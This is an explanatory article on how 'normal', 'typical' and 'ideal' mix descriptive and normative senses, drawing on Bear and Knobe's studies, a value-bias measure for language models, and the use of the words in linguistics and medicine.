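# Descriptive and normative readings of "normal", "typical" and "ideal" in AI models

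## The two senses of normal, typical and ideal

English speakers use the words "normal", "typical" and, less often, "ideal" both to describe how things are and to say how they ought to be. If asked "What is a normal number of hours of TV a day?", one person will answer with the amount that people actually watch, another with the amount that is good for them, and another with something in between, and none of them has misunderstood the question. AI language models get such questions too, and any single figure they give fits some senses of the word better than others. The difference can matter to the person asking. For example, someone who wants to know how their drinking compares with other people's learns little from the recommended limit, while someone who wants to know whether their drinking is safe may take false comfort from the average.

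For television, there are figures for all of these answers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives an average of 2.61 hours a day for 2025. The figure comes from the bureau's *American Time Use Survey* (2026), for which interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over and asked each to account for the previous day. It includes television only as a main activity, so having it on in the background during dinner doesn't count.

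A recommended amount is harder to find, because health bodies tend to set limits on screen time in general. The Canadian Society for Exercise Physiology's *Canadian 24-Hour Movement Guidelines for Adults aged 18-64 years* come close, advising no more than three hours of recreational screen time a day, including time on phones and games. Statistics Canada's *Adherence to physical activity, sedentary time and screen-time recommendations among adults* reports that only 57.0% of Canadian adults kept within this limit in 2022–2024.

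In *Normality* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked one group of people to guess the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, another to give the ideal number and a third to give a normal number. The mean answers were 4.00 for average, 2.34 for ideal and 3.03 for normal, so the normal number fell between the other two.

### Two senses, and a blend

Speakers use a word such as "normal" in a **descriptive sense** to report what is frequent, average or representative, and in a **normative sense** to say what is good, healthy, proper or desirable. Some authors call the normative sense "prescriptive" or "evaluative". If everyone began to watch twice as much television tomorrow, the normal amount in the descriptive sense would double, but the normal amount in the normative sense would stay the same. If doctors instead discovered that television was harmless and nobody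 changed their habits, only the normal amount in the normative sense would change.

Bear and Knobe think the everyday notion of normal would shift in both cases. In their view, people have a single idea of what is normal, which draws on both the average and the ideal. This **blended sense** differs from ambiguity. The word "bank" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings, and nobody uses it to mean something between a riverbank and a lender. With "normal", an answer of three hours might fall between the average and the ideal.

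### The words one by one

"Normal" easily takes either sense. Merriam-Webster lists, under the same numbered heading, "approximating the statistical average or norm" and "within a range considered safe, healthy, or optimal". Normal rainfall illustrates the statistical meaning and normal blood pressure the healthy one. The dictionary's sorting seems doubtful in places. It files a sentence about blood sugar "within normal range" under the statistical meaning, although a doctor reading out blood sugar and blood pressure from the same chart would hardly notice a change of sense. The word comes from the Latin *norma*, a carpenter's square used to check whether a corner is a right angle, so its origin is not purely statistical.

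"Typical" is mostly descriptive. Calling a traffic jam typical doesn't praise it. In its note on synonyms, Merriam-Webster ties "normal" to what is most usual or expected, and "typical" to "showing all important traits of a type, class, or group". Something can therefore be typical of its group and still be rare. This definition also leaves room for evaluation. A student who asks for a typical sonnet probably wants one that shows the form well, not the average of all the sonnets ever written. Psychologists find the same ambiguity in prototypes, the members of a category that people treat as most representative, because a prototype can be the average member or the best example. Bear and Knobe included ratings of "good example" among their measures of how prototypical something is.

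"Ideal" usually expresses a value judgement, so the ideal number of hours of TV is the best number. But scientists also use the word for a deliberate simplification. The molecules of an ideal gas take up no room and do not attract one another. Physicists study such a gas because its behaviour is easy to calculate, not because they think it is better than a real one. The sociologist Max Weber used "ideal type" for a picture that a scholar builds by exaggerating certain features of, say, bureaucracy, to compare real offices with it. This use fits neither the descriptive nor the normative sense, because an ideal type is not the average office and need not be a good one. A request to "describe an ideal bureaucracy" could therefore mean Weber's construct or an office that deals with letters promptly.

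### How the average came apart from the normal

Cowles and Knobe argue in *The Average Isn't Normal* that before the nineteenth century scientists tended to use an openly value-laden notion of the normal, and that routine comparison with the statistical average came later. For physicians, "the normal state" was a healthy one. The "normal curve" began, with the mathematicians Laplace and Gauss, as a plot of errors in measurement, and only gradually did scientists come to see it as a pattern in nature itself. In the 1830s the statistician Adolphe Quetelet used the idea of an "average man" to apply statistical laws to human conduct. Francis Galton, a founder of the eugenics movement, later regarded average intelligence as something to improve upon. By 1900 a "normal heart" could mean either one that pumps as it should or the average heart of some population, which might pump badly. The two senses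 were never cleanly separated, and in 1920 the statistician Karl Pearson complained that the name "normal curve" led people to think other distributions abnormal. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1990), in *The Taming of Chance*, credits Auguste Comte with voicing, and partly inventing, the tension between the normal as the existing average and the normal as a perfection to strive for. Cowles and Knobe conclude that scientists' habit of comparing things with a bare average is what needs explaining, since ordinary people mix in values all the time.

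### Mean, median and mode

Even in its descriptive sense, "typical" can refer to the **mean** (the total divided by the number of cases), the **median** (the middle value when the cases are in order) or the **mode** (the most common value). Cowles and Knobe use a toy example of four people who watched 4, 0.5, 2.5 and 7 hours of television yesterday. The mean is 3.5 hours, and the median, halfway between the two middle values, is 3.25. There is no mode because no value repeats. If the heaviest viewer had watched for 15 hours instead of 7, the mean would rise to 5.5 and the median would stay the same.

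Television viewing shows how far apart the mean and the mode can be. On a given day in 2025, 74.3% of Americans watched television, for an average of 3.51 hours, which makes the mean across all Americans 2.61 hours. But the most common amount was probably zero, because 25.7% watched none and the viewers' times varied widely. If "normal" refers to the mode, "no television at all" would then be a correct but very misleading answer to a question about how much Americans watch on a normal day.

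The average also depends on the population. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2013–17, Americans aged 65 and over watched an average of 4.23 hours of television a day, while parents of a child under six watched 1.84. An accurate national average can therefore be wrong for nearly everyone the questioner has in mind.

### Measuring the lean towards the ideal

To say how far an answer departs from the average, and in which direction, researchers need a common scale for hours, calories and drinks. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, supplied one for language models, in an early version of the paper that they later published as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). They call the lean **value bias** and write its scaled form as α̂ ("alpha-hat"). In simplified notation:

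α̂ = (average − answer) / (average − ideal)

An answer equal to the average scores 0, and an answer equal to the ideal scores 1. A negative score means the answer is on the opposite side of the average from the ideal, and a score above 1 means it is beyond the ideal. For Bear and Knobe's television figures, the score is (4.00 − 3.03) / (4.00 − 2.34) = 0.58, so the normal amount was a little more than halfway from the average to the ideal.

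The formula works just as well where the ideal is higher than the average. For weekly hours of exercise, Bear and Knobe's participants put the average at 5.37, the ideal at 7.31 and the normal amount at 6.77, so α̂ is 0.72. The formula works badly where the average and the ideal are nearly equal. For monthly calls to one's parents, participants put the average at 6.04, the ideal at 6.00 and the normal number at 5.23. The resulting α̂ of about 20 is an artefact of dividing by the difference between the average and the ideal, which is only 0.04.

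The "average" of 4.00 hours in the calculation is what people guessed, which was higher than the measured mean of 2.77 hours for 2013–17. Using the measured mean instead lowers α̂ from 0.58 to −0.60, which makes people's idea of the normal seem to lean away from the ideal. The guess is the right figure for studying how people's own beliefs combine, and Sivaprasad and colleagues took the average and the ideal from the model under test for the same reason. This means α̂ doesn't measure accuracy, and a model with a badly mistaken average could still get a perfect score of 0.

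A positive α̂ also doesn't prove that values influenced the answers. Many habits have a long upper tail, with a few people who drink or watch television far more than the rest, and this puts the median below the mean. If people also disapprove of the habit, the ideal lies below the mean too. A respondent who took "normal" to mean the median would then appear to lean towards the ideal without having considered it. Habits that people approve of, such as exercise, make a better test, because a long upper tail would put the median further from the ideal than the mean is.

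A group's score can also hide differences among its members. If 58% of respondents gave the ideal and 42% gave the average, the mean reply would score 0.58 even though no respondent had a notion that blended the two.

### Where a model's answer comes from

"What is a normal number of hours of TV a day?" is an **underspecified request** because it leaves out information needed to determine what counts as a good answer, in this case the sense of "normal" and the population. A model's **default reading** is the sense its answer follows when neither the request nor its context makes clear which sense is meant. Training shapes this default in stages.

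In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. A model trained only in this way is a **base model**. Given the opening "A normal amount of TV is", it continues with whatever its training makes probable. The continuation reflects what people write about television, and only indirectly how much they watch. Because people write health advice and complaints about their children as well as survey results, a base model has already learned from many opinions about how much television is too much.

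Developers then train the base model further, usually in two steps. The first, instruction tuning, uses examples of requests with suitable replies. The second, **preference tuning**, makes the replies that people prefer more probable. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare several replies to the same request and choose the one they like best, which may not be the one closest to the statistics. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies score well with the reward model. The result is a **tuned model**, the kind most people use in a chatbot.

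Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Many create an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps, guided by the prompt. The choice between the two senses is harder to avoid in a picture than in text. A written reply about a normal family can mention both an average and a range, but a picture has to show a specific number of people, with specific ages and skin colours, in a specific setting.

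## How people combine the average and the ideal

Bear and Knobe's television figures come from the first of four studies of how people judge what is normal. The studies are good evidence that values affect these judgements, but weaker evidence that each person has the blended notion of the normal that Bear and Knobe propose.

### Twenty everyday quantities

For the first study, Bear and Knobe recruited 92 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to the average, ideal and normal groups. The study asked about 20 quantities, including hours of television, calories eaten in a day and the minutes a doctor runs late. Using separate groups kept people from basing a normal number on an average and an ideal they had just written down, but it also meant that no one gave all three answers. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected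 the average and the ideal to differ, so the results can't show how often they differ in everyday life.

They then tested how well the averages and ideals predicted the normal amounts across the 20 quantities, in a regression on the logarithms of the group means. With the ideal held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the average went with an increase of 0.70 standard deviations in the normal amount. The corresponding coefficient for the ideal, with the average held constant, was 0.33. Averages alone explained 93% of the variation in the normal amounts, and adding the ideals raised this to 96%. The ideals could add little because most of the variation came from differences in scale between the quantities, such as about 2,000 calories a day and a handful of computer crashes a month, which the averages already captured. A measure of fit that penalises extra predictors favoured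 the model with both by a ratio of 269 to 1.

In an earlier account of the same survey, Bear and Knobe (2015), in *Folk Judgments of Normality*, used a formula that is easier to interpret:

N = bI + (1 − b)A

Here N is the normal amount, I is the ideal, A is the average, and b is the weight that people put on the ideal. Solving for b gives the formula for value bias, so b is in effect a single α̂ fitted to all 20 quantities. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.18 to 0.39, which corresponds to a normal amount about a fifth to two fifths of the way from the average to the ideal on the logarithmic scale.

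Scores for single quantities vary much more. The table gives α̂ for 13 of them, calculated from the means in Bear and Knobe's 2017 paper.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International conflicts per decade | 19.30 | 1.59 | 4.82 | 0.82 |
| Computer crashes per month | 4.78 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.74 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 | 0.74 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 | 0.60 |
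| Servings of vegetables per month | 34.81 | 67.67 | 51.97 | 0.52 |
| Sugary drinks per week | 9.67 | 3.52 | 7.30 | 0.39 |
| Phone checks per day | 45.33 | 13.12 | 37.17 | 0.25 |
| Calories per day | 2159.26 | 1757.84 | 2063.33 | 0.24 |
| Middle-school students bullied (%) | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 | 0.01 |
| Books read per year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 | −0.01 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 | −0.05 |
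| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 | −0.07 |
| Times cleaning home per month | 5.57 | 6.75 | 4.72 | −0.72 |

Across all 20 quantities, the median α̂ is 0.25. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of them, or 70%. Bear and Knobe compared this with a chance rate of one third, since a number can also fall beyond the average or beyond the ideal. Their count gives marginal cases the same weight as clear ones. For example, it includes bullying, where the normal figure differs from the average by only a third of a percentage point.

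### Why the quantities differ

No obvious rule separates the high scores from the low ones. How much control people have could explain only some of the scores. People may think of the ideal when a question concerns their own conduct, which they can change, and of the average when it concerns something they can only put up with, such as a late doctor. That would fit the scores for lies and exercise, but not those for computer crashes and wars, which are two of the highest even though most people can do little about either. The kind of wrongdoing doesn't explain the differences either, because cheating on an exam scores 0.60 and cheating on taxes scores −0.07.

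Some of the scores may have little to do with values. With about 30 guesses in each group, a few people who think that everybody lies a hundred times a week can raise the mean guess a lot, and the group that gave normal amounts may have included no such people. Also, if people take "normal" to mean something like the median, the normal amount should usually be below the mean, whatever the ideal is. It was below the mean for 15 of the 20 quantities, and on the ideal side of the mean for 15 of the 20. "A bit less than the mean" therefore predicts the direction as often as "towards the ideal" does. The two rules give different predictions only for the four quantities whose ideal is higher than their average. The normal amount moved towards the ideal for exercise and vegetables, and away from it for books and house-cleaning.

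Bear and Knobe accept that something besides the average and the ideal must play a part, and they mention beliefs about the median or the mode as one candidate. In unpublished work with a third researcher, they repeated the survey with a larger sample. In the original survey, the normal amount had not fallen between the average and the ideal for six quantities. The same was true for three of those six in the repeat, which suggests that some of the exceptions are real and others were noise, but they don't name the three.

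### "Large", "small" and "many"

Bear and Knobe's second study tested whether values also affect how people use "large" and "small", since the effect might have been a quirk of the word "normal". Calling an amount large compares it with an unstated standard, and they suspected that this standard is the normal amount rather than the average. They showed 101 new people one number for each of the 20 quantities, between half and one and a half times the average, and asked them to rate it from "very small" to "very large". They then fitted a line to the ratings and took the point where it crossed "neither" as the standard.

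The ideal had far less influence here, with a coefficient of 0.04, compared with 0.97 for the average. For television, the standard was 3.83 hours, ten minutes below the average of 4.00 hours. Bear and Knobe conclude from this difference that people regard the average as abnormally large.

The size of the effect also depends on which numbers the researchers ask about. In the 2015 version of this study, Bear and Knobe drew half of the numbers from between the average and the ideal and the rest from either side. The coefficient for the ideal was 0.23, and the standard for television was 3.15 hours, almost exactly halfway between the average and the ideal. For phone checks, the standard was about 30 a day in 2015 and 41 in the later study. Each person saw only one number per quantity, so nobody could have been picking the middle of a range. Still, the standard moved towards the centre of the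 numbers the researchers used, and people may treat the number in a question as a hint about what is plausible. In the 2017 paper, Bear and Knobe checked for an artefact by shuffling the ratings 100 times and recalculating the standards. The coefficient for the ideal was always smaller in the shuffled data than in the real data. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size remains unclear.

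Paul Egré and Florian Cova found a similar effect with the word "many". They told people that half of the children in a fire had died and half had survived. People were more willing to agree that many children died than that many survived. Bear and Knobe's explanation is that "many" means more than the normal number, and the badness of a child's death lowers the number that seems normal. But the explanation could also be purely statistical. Children seldom die, so compared with what usually happens, five deaths among ten children are many and five survivors are few.

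### Typical members of a kind

In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had people rate members of various categories on several scales, including how similar each was to other members, how familiar it was and how well it served some goal. For clothing, the goal rating was how necessary it is to wear the item. These goal ratings helped predict which members people called good examples. *Ad Hoc Categories*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, where the ideal is zero calories even though hardly any food meets it. Later researchers found that ideals also mattered in everyday categories with no such obvious purpose.

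In Bear and Knobe's third study, 542 people rated 48 short descriptions, six for each of eight categories, including teachers, dogs, salads and hospitals. Some people rated how average each example was, and others how ideal. The rest rated whether it was a "good", "paradigmatic" or "prototypical" example, and Bear and Knobe averaged these three ratings into one prototypicality score. The score rose by 0.52 points for each point of averageness and by 0.39 for each point of idealness. Averageness alone explained half of the variation in the scores, and adding idealness raised this to 87%.

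The phrase "good example" is a problem because it sounds like praise. Kim and Murphy had raised a similar objection in 2011, arguing that people who hear "the best example" may think they are supposed to pick the best one. When they used wording chosen to avoid this, adults treated average members as representative and showed no sign of favouring ideal ones.

Bear and Knobe's published ratings depend heavily on how the question is worded. Each category had an ordinary member, such as a teacher who knows the material but is dull, and a superb one, such as a teacher who inspires every student and gets them into good colleges. On the "good example" question, the superb members scored higher than the ordinary ones in all eight categories, with means of 6.05 and 4.57 out of 7. On the "prototypical example" question, the superb members scored lower in all eight, with means of 3.99 and 5.38, a reversal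 that is hidden if the questions are averaged into one score.

The ideal still influenced ratings when people were asked how "prototypical" an example was. Each category also had a member that was good without being extraordinary, such as a well-trained, friendly dog. People rated these as less average than the ordinary members (4.65 against 5.53) but just as prototypical (5.39 against 5.38). Being good seems to make up for being a little unusual, as long as the example isn't so good that it is rare. Only about nine people gave each rating, so the means for a single example are rough, but the pattern across categories is fairly clear.

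### Children and the stinkiest skunk

Young children are much more likely than adults to choose an extreme animal to represent its species. In *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?*, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2019) showed children and adults five animals of one species that differed in a single characteristic, such as five cheetahs from slowest to fastest. Some participants gave a prize to the best cheetah. Others chose one for a book that would teach a visitor from another planet about cheetahs. Children aged five and six chose extreme animals for the book as readily as for the prize. Older children and adults also gave the prize to extreme animals, but chose animals closer to the middle of the range for the book.

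The children also expected other animals to resemble the extreme one. Asked to guess whether an unseen cheetah would share a new trait with the fastest cheetah or with the one of average speed, the five- and six-year-olds chose the fastest 65% of the time and the adults 10%. The children may have thought the fastest cheetah would make the clearest lesson, so in a second study Foster-Hanson and Rhodes dropped the book and asked for "the real cheetah-y cheetah". The choices shifted with age in the same way, and by nine or ten children chose much as adults did.

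"Ideal" has an unusual meaning in these studies. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes used it for the animal with the most of whatever trait its species is supposed to have, so their ideal skunk is the stinkiest one. The smell is unpleasant for people, but it is ideal for the skunk because it keeps predators away.

The third study used invented animals. When participants learned that a feature helped the animal survive, for example that a longer snout helped it dig for food, even adults picked the extreme animal as most representative. They did not do so without that information. A belief about what a feature is for can therefore overturn adults' preference for the average.

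Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, propose a reason why people mix frequency with value. When people notice that most zebras have stripes, they tend to assume that the stripes serve a purpose, such as camouflage. They then judge zebras as better or worse by that purpose, which affects which zebras seem typical. In four studies with 591 people, participants often explained common features by their function, and these explanations changed judgements of what was typical. The account suits animals because people readily assume that animals' features have a purpose. It is less clear how it would extend to television, since few people think that the average amount of viewing exists because it serves a purpose.

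### An invented tool

People already have years of experience with television and grandmothers, so surveys about them can't show cause and effect. In their fourth study, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" and controlled what people learned about it. Each of the 302 participants saw 100 stagnars for one second apiece. Some saw mostly short stagnars, averaging about 415 pixels on the screen, and others saw mostly long ones, averaging about 585. Each stagnar had a grade from A to F for how well it worked, based on how close it was to an ideal length that the researchers picked at random for each participant.

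Afterwards, some participants moved a slider to make a stagnar of normal length. The average (coefficient 0.23) and the ideal (0.32) both affected where they placed it. Bear and Knobe had set the average and the ideal independently, so the effect of one could not be a proxy for the effect of the other, as it might be for lies or computer crashes.

A control group used the same slider to make an average stagnar. This tested whether the grades had distorted people's memory of the lengths. If participants had remembered the A-grade tools best, the ideal would have pulled their average towards it as well. But the ideal's coefficient in this group was −0.17, so people placed the average slightly further from the ideal than they otherwise would have. The ideal's effect on "normal" therefore came from the word and not from a mistaken memory of the lengths.

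A second version with 389 people replaced the slider with ratings of how large or small various stagnars were. The coefficients were 0.37 for the average and 0.21 for the ideal. Bear and Knobe report that they looked at the data after 150 participants, found no significant effect of the ideal and then recruited more people. Collecting data until an effect appears raises the risk of a false positive. To show by how much, they calculated a corrected p-value, which can never fall below 0.05 after such a decision. It was about 0.050001, so the extra look at the data did little harm.

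The weight people give the ideal varies across these experiments. In their first stagnar experiment, which also used "large" and "small", Bear and Knobe showed people only ten stagnars, each with a green bar of the ideal length under it. The coefficient was 0.65 for the ideal and 0.19 for the average. The constant display of the ideal probably explains much of the difference. Any estimate of the ideal's weight, such as 30%, should therefore take into account how prominent the ideal is.

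### One blended notion or two kinds of people

Each person in the television survey answered only one kind of question, so the survey can't show whether each person blends the average with the ideal or whether some people give the average and others the ideal. The stagnar study might show this, because the researchers knew the average and the ideal each participant had seen. Bear and Knobe report that 47% of the participants who set a normal length put it between the average and the ideal, significantly more than the third they would expect by chance.

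But one third is the wrong figure for comparison, because more settings than that could fall between the average and the ideal even if nobody aimed there. Suppose half of the participants aimed for the average length and half for the ideal length, and each missed slightly, equally often in either direction. Half of each group would land between the two lengths, making 50% of all settings. By the same reasoning, 75% would lie on the ideal side of the average and 75% on the average side of the ideal. The actual figures were 47%, 73% and 74%.

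The 47% is consistent with a mixture of participants, but also with a blend that everyone shared. A shared blend would give similar figures if people were careless enough with the slider, and they may have been, since the average and the ideal together explained only 15% of the variation in their settings. A fairer comparison would be to count how many of the control group's attempts at the average also fell between the two lengths.

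In the first two of four experiments in Wysocki's *Normality: a Two-Faced Concept* (2020), people's judgements of how normal something was varied with both how good and how frequent it was. Wysocki points out that both results could also arise if some people judged only by frequency and the rest only by goodness. In the fourth experiment, people judged scenarios on their own, and both factors influenced individual people's judgements. This is better evidence for a blend than anything in the stagnar study. However, the more a person responded to one factor, the less they responded to the other, so people seem to lie along a range from those who care mostly about frequency to those who care mostly about goodness.

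In Wysocki's third experiment, only frequency affected people's answers when they saw the scenarios one after another and could compare them. A person may therefore give a blended answer to one question and a purely descriptive answer to the next, depending on which other scenarios they can compare it with.

People who give blended answers might remember an average and an ideal separately and combine them only when asked what is normal, rather than store a blended notion in memory. Bear and Knobe admit that their studies don't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because people use words such as "normal" and "weird" constantly, and working out the answer each time would be laborious. People can also learn what is normal without learning what is common or good, for example by hearing others call something weird.

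If normality is a notion in its own right, it should affect other judgements. *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease* describes two preregistered experiments on what people count as a disease. Both the frequency of a condition and whether it was good or bad affected the answers, but the effect of frequency disappeared once the analysis took account of people's judgements of how normal the condition was. Stating outright whether a condition was normal had a much larger effect than its frequency. People seem to have used frequency to judge how normal a condition was, and then used that judgement to decide whether it was a disease.

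### Other languages, and whether the word is ambiguous

Values also influence what Polish speakers call normal. Szubert and Wysocki, in *Czy wyjątkowo łamliwe kości są mniej normalne niż wyjątkowo pomocna sąsiadka*, asked 124 people in Polish whether various traits were "normalny", on a scale from −2 to 2. They told participants that three of the traits each occur in one person in 20,000. Of these, an exceptional vocal range scored 0.62, eyes of different colours 0.48 and very brittle bones −0.29. Being right-handed, which is common and neither good nor bad, scored 1.48, well above everything else. A neighbour who cooks dinner every day for a disabled man scored 0.86, although participants had read that few people help their neighbours like this.

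Politeness may explain some of this, but probably not all of it. It is rude to tell a woman that her eyes are not normal, but people called brittle bones abnormal even though politeness would discourage that too.

Szubert and Wysocki conclude that "normalny" is not ambiguous in the way that "bank" is, because their participants' answers depended on both rarity and value. But the argument again relies on group averages, which weakens it. Answers about the helpful neighbour varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a scale four points long, compared with 0.84 for right-handedness. One would expect this spread if some participants considered how rare such a neighbour is and others considered how kind.

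Philosophers of language test whether a word is ambiguous by using it once with both meanings and checking whether the result sounds like a joke, as in "The newspaper fell off the table and fired its editor." Jon Bebb argued in 2023 that "normal" shows no such clash. In Bebb's example, one person drives a car with four wheels, another never breaks the speed limit, and both are normal drivers. The first is normal because most cars have four wheels and the second because obeying the limit is proper, but calling them both normal sounds fine to Bebb.

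Keller (2025), in *A new ‘normal’*, hears a clash in that sentence and gives a clearer example. People often reason that if rain makes the street wet and it has not rained, the street must be dry. This reasoning is common but invalid, since somebody may have washed a car. Other forms of argument are valid but rare. Calling both normal ways of reasoning sounds wrong to Keller, because the first is normal only in the sense of being common and the second only in the sense of being correct. Keller concedes that nobody can argue a reader into hearing such a clash.

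Keller therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about how sentences sound. Other words have the same two meanings as "normal". A "standard procedure" can be the usual one or the one that the rules require, and an operation that is "not regular" can be uncommon or improper. Keller reports the same double meaning in French, German, Greek and Italian. Coincidence is unlikely to explain why several words share this pair of meanings. Keller thinks the meanings are related because both refer to a pattern, either one that things tend to follow or one that they ought to follow.

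This is a good argument that "normal" has two senses, but it does not show that people always choose one of them. Someone who knows both senses can't tell which one a speaker means by a bare question about a normal amount of television. Three hours is then a reasonable hedge, since it isn't far wrong on either reading. Bear and Knobe's results would look much the same whether people were hedging or had a blended notion of normality. If the speaker makes the intended sense clear, intermediate answers should persist only if people have a blended notion.

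## Which sense a speaker means, and how context shows it

Speakers occasionally say which sense of "normal" they mean. *Asking the Right Question* (Fu, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) quotes a question posted on Reddit's advice forum: "Is this 'normal' — in the sense of, do other people experience this?" The poster presumably added the second half because readers might otherwise have discussed whether the experience was healthy. Most speakers don't specify the sense, so listeners have to infer it from the wording, the subject, the speaker's likely purpose and anything the speaker said earlier.

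### Cues in the wording

The words around "normal" often don't show which sense the speaker means. In "normal for a two-year-old", the last three words specify the population but not the sense. Someone who hears that tantrums are normal for a two-year-old still doesn't know whether most two-year-olds have them or whether tantrums are harmless at that age. "A normal amount" refers to a quantity, but that quantity could be the average or the recommended limit. Bear and Knobe's participants gave answers between the two when asked with this wording.

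"Is it normal to…" usually introduces something the speaker does, feels or is thinking of doing. If someone asks "Is it normal to check your partner's phone?", a yes sounds like permission, even if the person answering only meant that many people do it. Other speakers want reassurance, or want to know whether to act, as when a runner asks whether chest pain after a race is normal. The speaker's purpose doesn't always show which sense they mean, though. The Reddit poster asked how common an experience was, and may well have wanted reassurance, since people take comfort in learning that others share their troubles.

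The value judgement in "ideal for" depends on a purpose. A van that is ideal for a family of seven is a nuisance to someone who lives alone and parks on the street.

A contrast can settle which sense a speaker means. Keller points out that the opposite of "normal" is "unusual" in one sense and "defective" in the other. A tenant who asks "Is this noise normal, or is something wrong with the boiler?" is clearly using the second. Small changes in grammar can matter too. "That is the rule here" tends to describe what usually happens, while "These are the rules here" tells people what to do. Keller also rearranges Bebb's sentence about the two normal drivers so that the one who never speeds comes before the one whose car has four wheels. Keller suspects that readers then settle on the normative sense at once and stumble when they reach the four wheels. This is one philosopher's intuition, not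 an experimental result, but it fits the common experience of having to reread a sentence.

### Subject, purpose and earlier remarks

For some subjects, such as rainfall, "normal" can only be descriptive, because nobody blames a month for being wet. Keller takes a test from the philosopher G. H. von Wright, who compared the laws of nature with the laws of the state. If something breaks a supposed law of nature, scientists have to correct the law, but if a driver passes a red light, the driver has to change. The same test can apply to "normal", since a speaker who means it descriptively would revise the figure when something departs from it, while one who means it normatively would complain about the thing.

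Listeners also use facts to rule out a sense. According to official data that Bebb cites, Bebb's driver who never exceeds the speed limit isn't ordinary in Britain. A listener who knows this will take "normal driver" to mean a proper one. A listener who believes that nearly everyone keeps to the limit can't rule out either sense this way, because the driver would be normal in both.

The speaker's intended use of the answer is often the best guide to which sense they mean. An advertiser who asks about a normal amount of television needs to know how much people watch. A parent setting a household rule probably wants a recommendation, although some parents want to know what other families allow.

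Earlier remarks can reveal this purpose. Fu and colleagues tested how well people infer it, using stories from the advice forum with the questions removed. They paired each story with two questions, the writer's own and one from a similar story. In one case, a tired person has a programming lesson in two hours, and a cup of coffee hasn't helped. The question from the similar story, "Is it even possible to be addicted to coffee?", fits the subject, but the writer had asked "How can I energize myself?"

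Human judges rated the writer's own question as compatible with the story and likely in 81% of cases, against 15% for the other question. This gap makes the task look easier than it was, because 41% of the wrong questions plainly contradicted the story or had nothing to do with it. Even so, people can often tell from background alone what someone wants to know. The study didn't test whether they can also tell which sense of an ambiguous word the person means.

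### The inference as a formula

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how these cues combine:

P(sense | words, context) ∝ P(words | sense, context) × P(sense | context)

The last term is the probability of each sense before the listener hears the question, given who is speaking and why. The term before it is the probability that a speaker who meant that sense would choose these words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two terms for each sense, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one.

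A statistician checking a sleep survey might ask, "Is it normal for a two-year-old to wake three times a night?" to find out how common this is, while a worried parent might ask the same question to find out whether their child is healthy. Suppose, for illustration, that people who want a frequency choose the word "normal" half as often as people who want a judgement about health, because they could ask "How common is it?" instead.

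| Speaker | Sense | Probability before the question | Probability of these words | Product | Probability after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Descriptive | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Statistician | Normative | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Parent | Descriptive | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Parent | Normative | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The same sentence is probably about frequency when the statistician says it and about health when the parent does. If the parent had begun with "The doctor says she's fine, I just wonder whether other parents are up all night too", the listener might start from the same 0.90 as for the statistician and reach the same result.

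The table ignores how the probability of the words depends on the speaker. A statistician who wants a frequency would seldom use a word as vague as "normal". If the probability that they would is 0.05 instead of 0.20, the probability of the descriptive sense falls from 82% to 53%. When a careful speaker uses a vague word, it suggests that they want something other than a statistic.

The formula also makes the idea of hedging more precise. A listener who is unsure of the sense might answer with a mean of the average and the ideal, weighted by the probability of each sense. The α̂ of that answer equals the probability of the normative sense. Hedgers would therefore produce Bear and Knobe's score of 0.58 for television if they thought it 58% likely that the researchers wanted the ideal. A listener who thinks speakers have a blended notion of normality can add it to the table as a third sense.

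### Normal test results

Medicine has worked-out versions of both senses but still uses the word "normal" loosely. The word remains common in diagnostic manuals, although the blog post *What Is Normal?* (2017) maintains that doctors have moved away from it because it is imprecise and may carry a moral judgement. Rost, Favaretto and De Clercq (2022) report in *Normality in medicine* that "normal" occurs 19 times in the 1952 edition of the American manual of mental disorders and 366 times in the much longer 2013 edition. It occurs 1,445 times in the current International Classification of Diseases, in phrases such as "normal delivery", "normal skin" and "normal grief". The researchers find it unclear whether the word refers there to a statistical standard, a value judgement or health.

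Clinical laboratories have been more careful with the word "normal". Until the 1960s, each laboratory worked out its own "normal range" from a poorly defined group of patients. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, lists what people might take "normal" to mean in that phrase: healthy, following a bell curve, most common, worth aspiring to, or harmless. In 1969, Gräsbeck and Saris presented the **reference interval** as a replacement. To set one, a laboratory recruits people free of relevant disease, measures them and takes the middle 95% of the results. The recommended minimum is 120 people, which puts 114 inside the interval and three beyond each end.

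To set a reference interval, somebody first judges which people are healthy, then calculates the interval from their test results. By design, one healthy person in 20 falls outside the interval on any given test. If a healthy person has ten independent tests, the chance that all ten results fall inside is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four in ten healthy people would get at least one "abnormal" result. Tests on the same person are not really independent, so the true share is probably lower.

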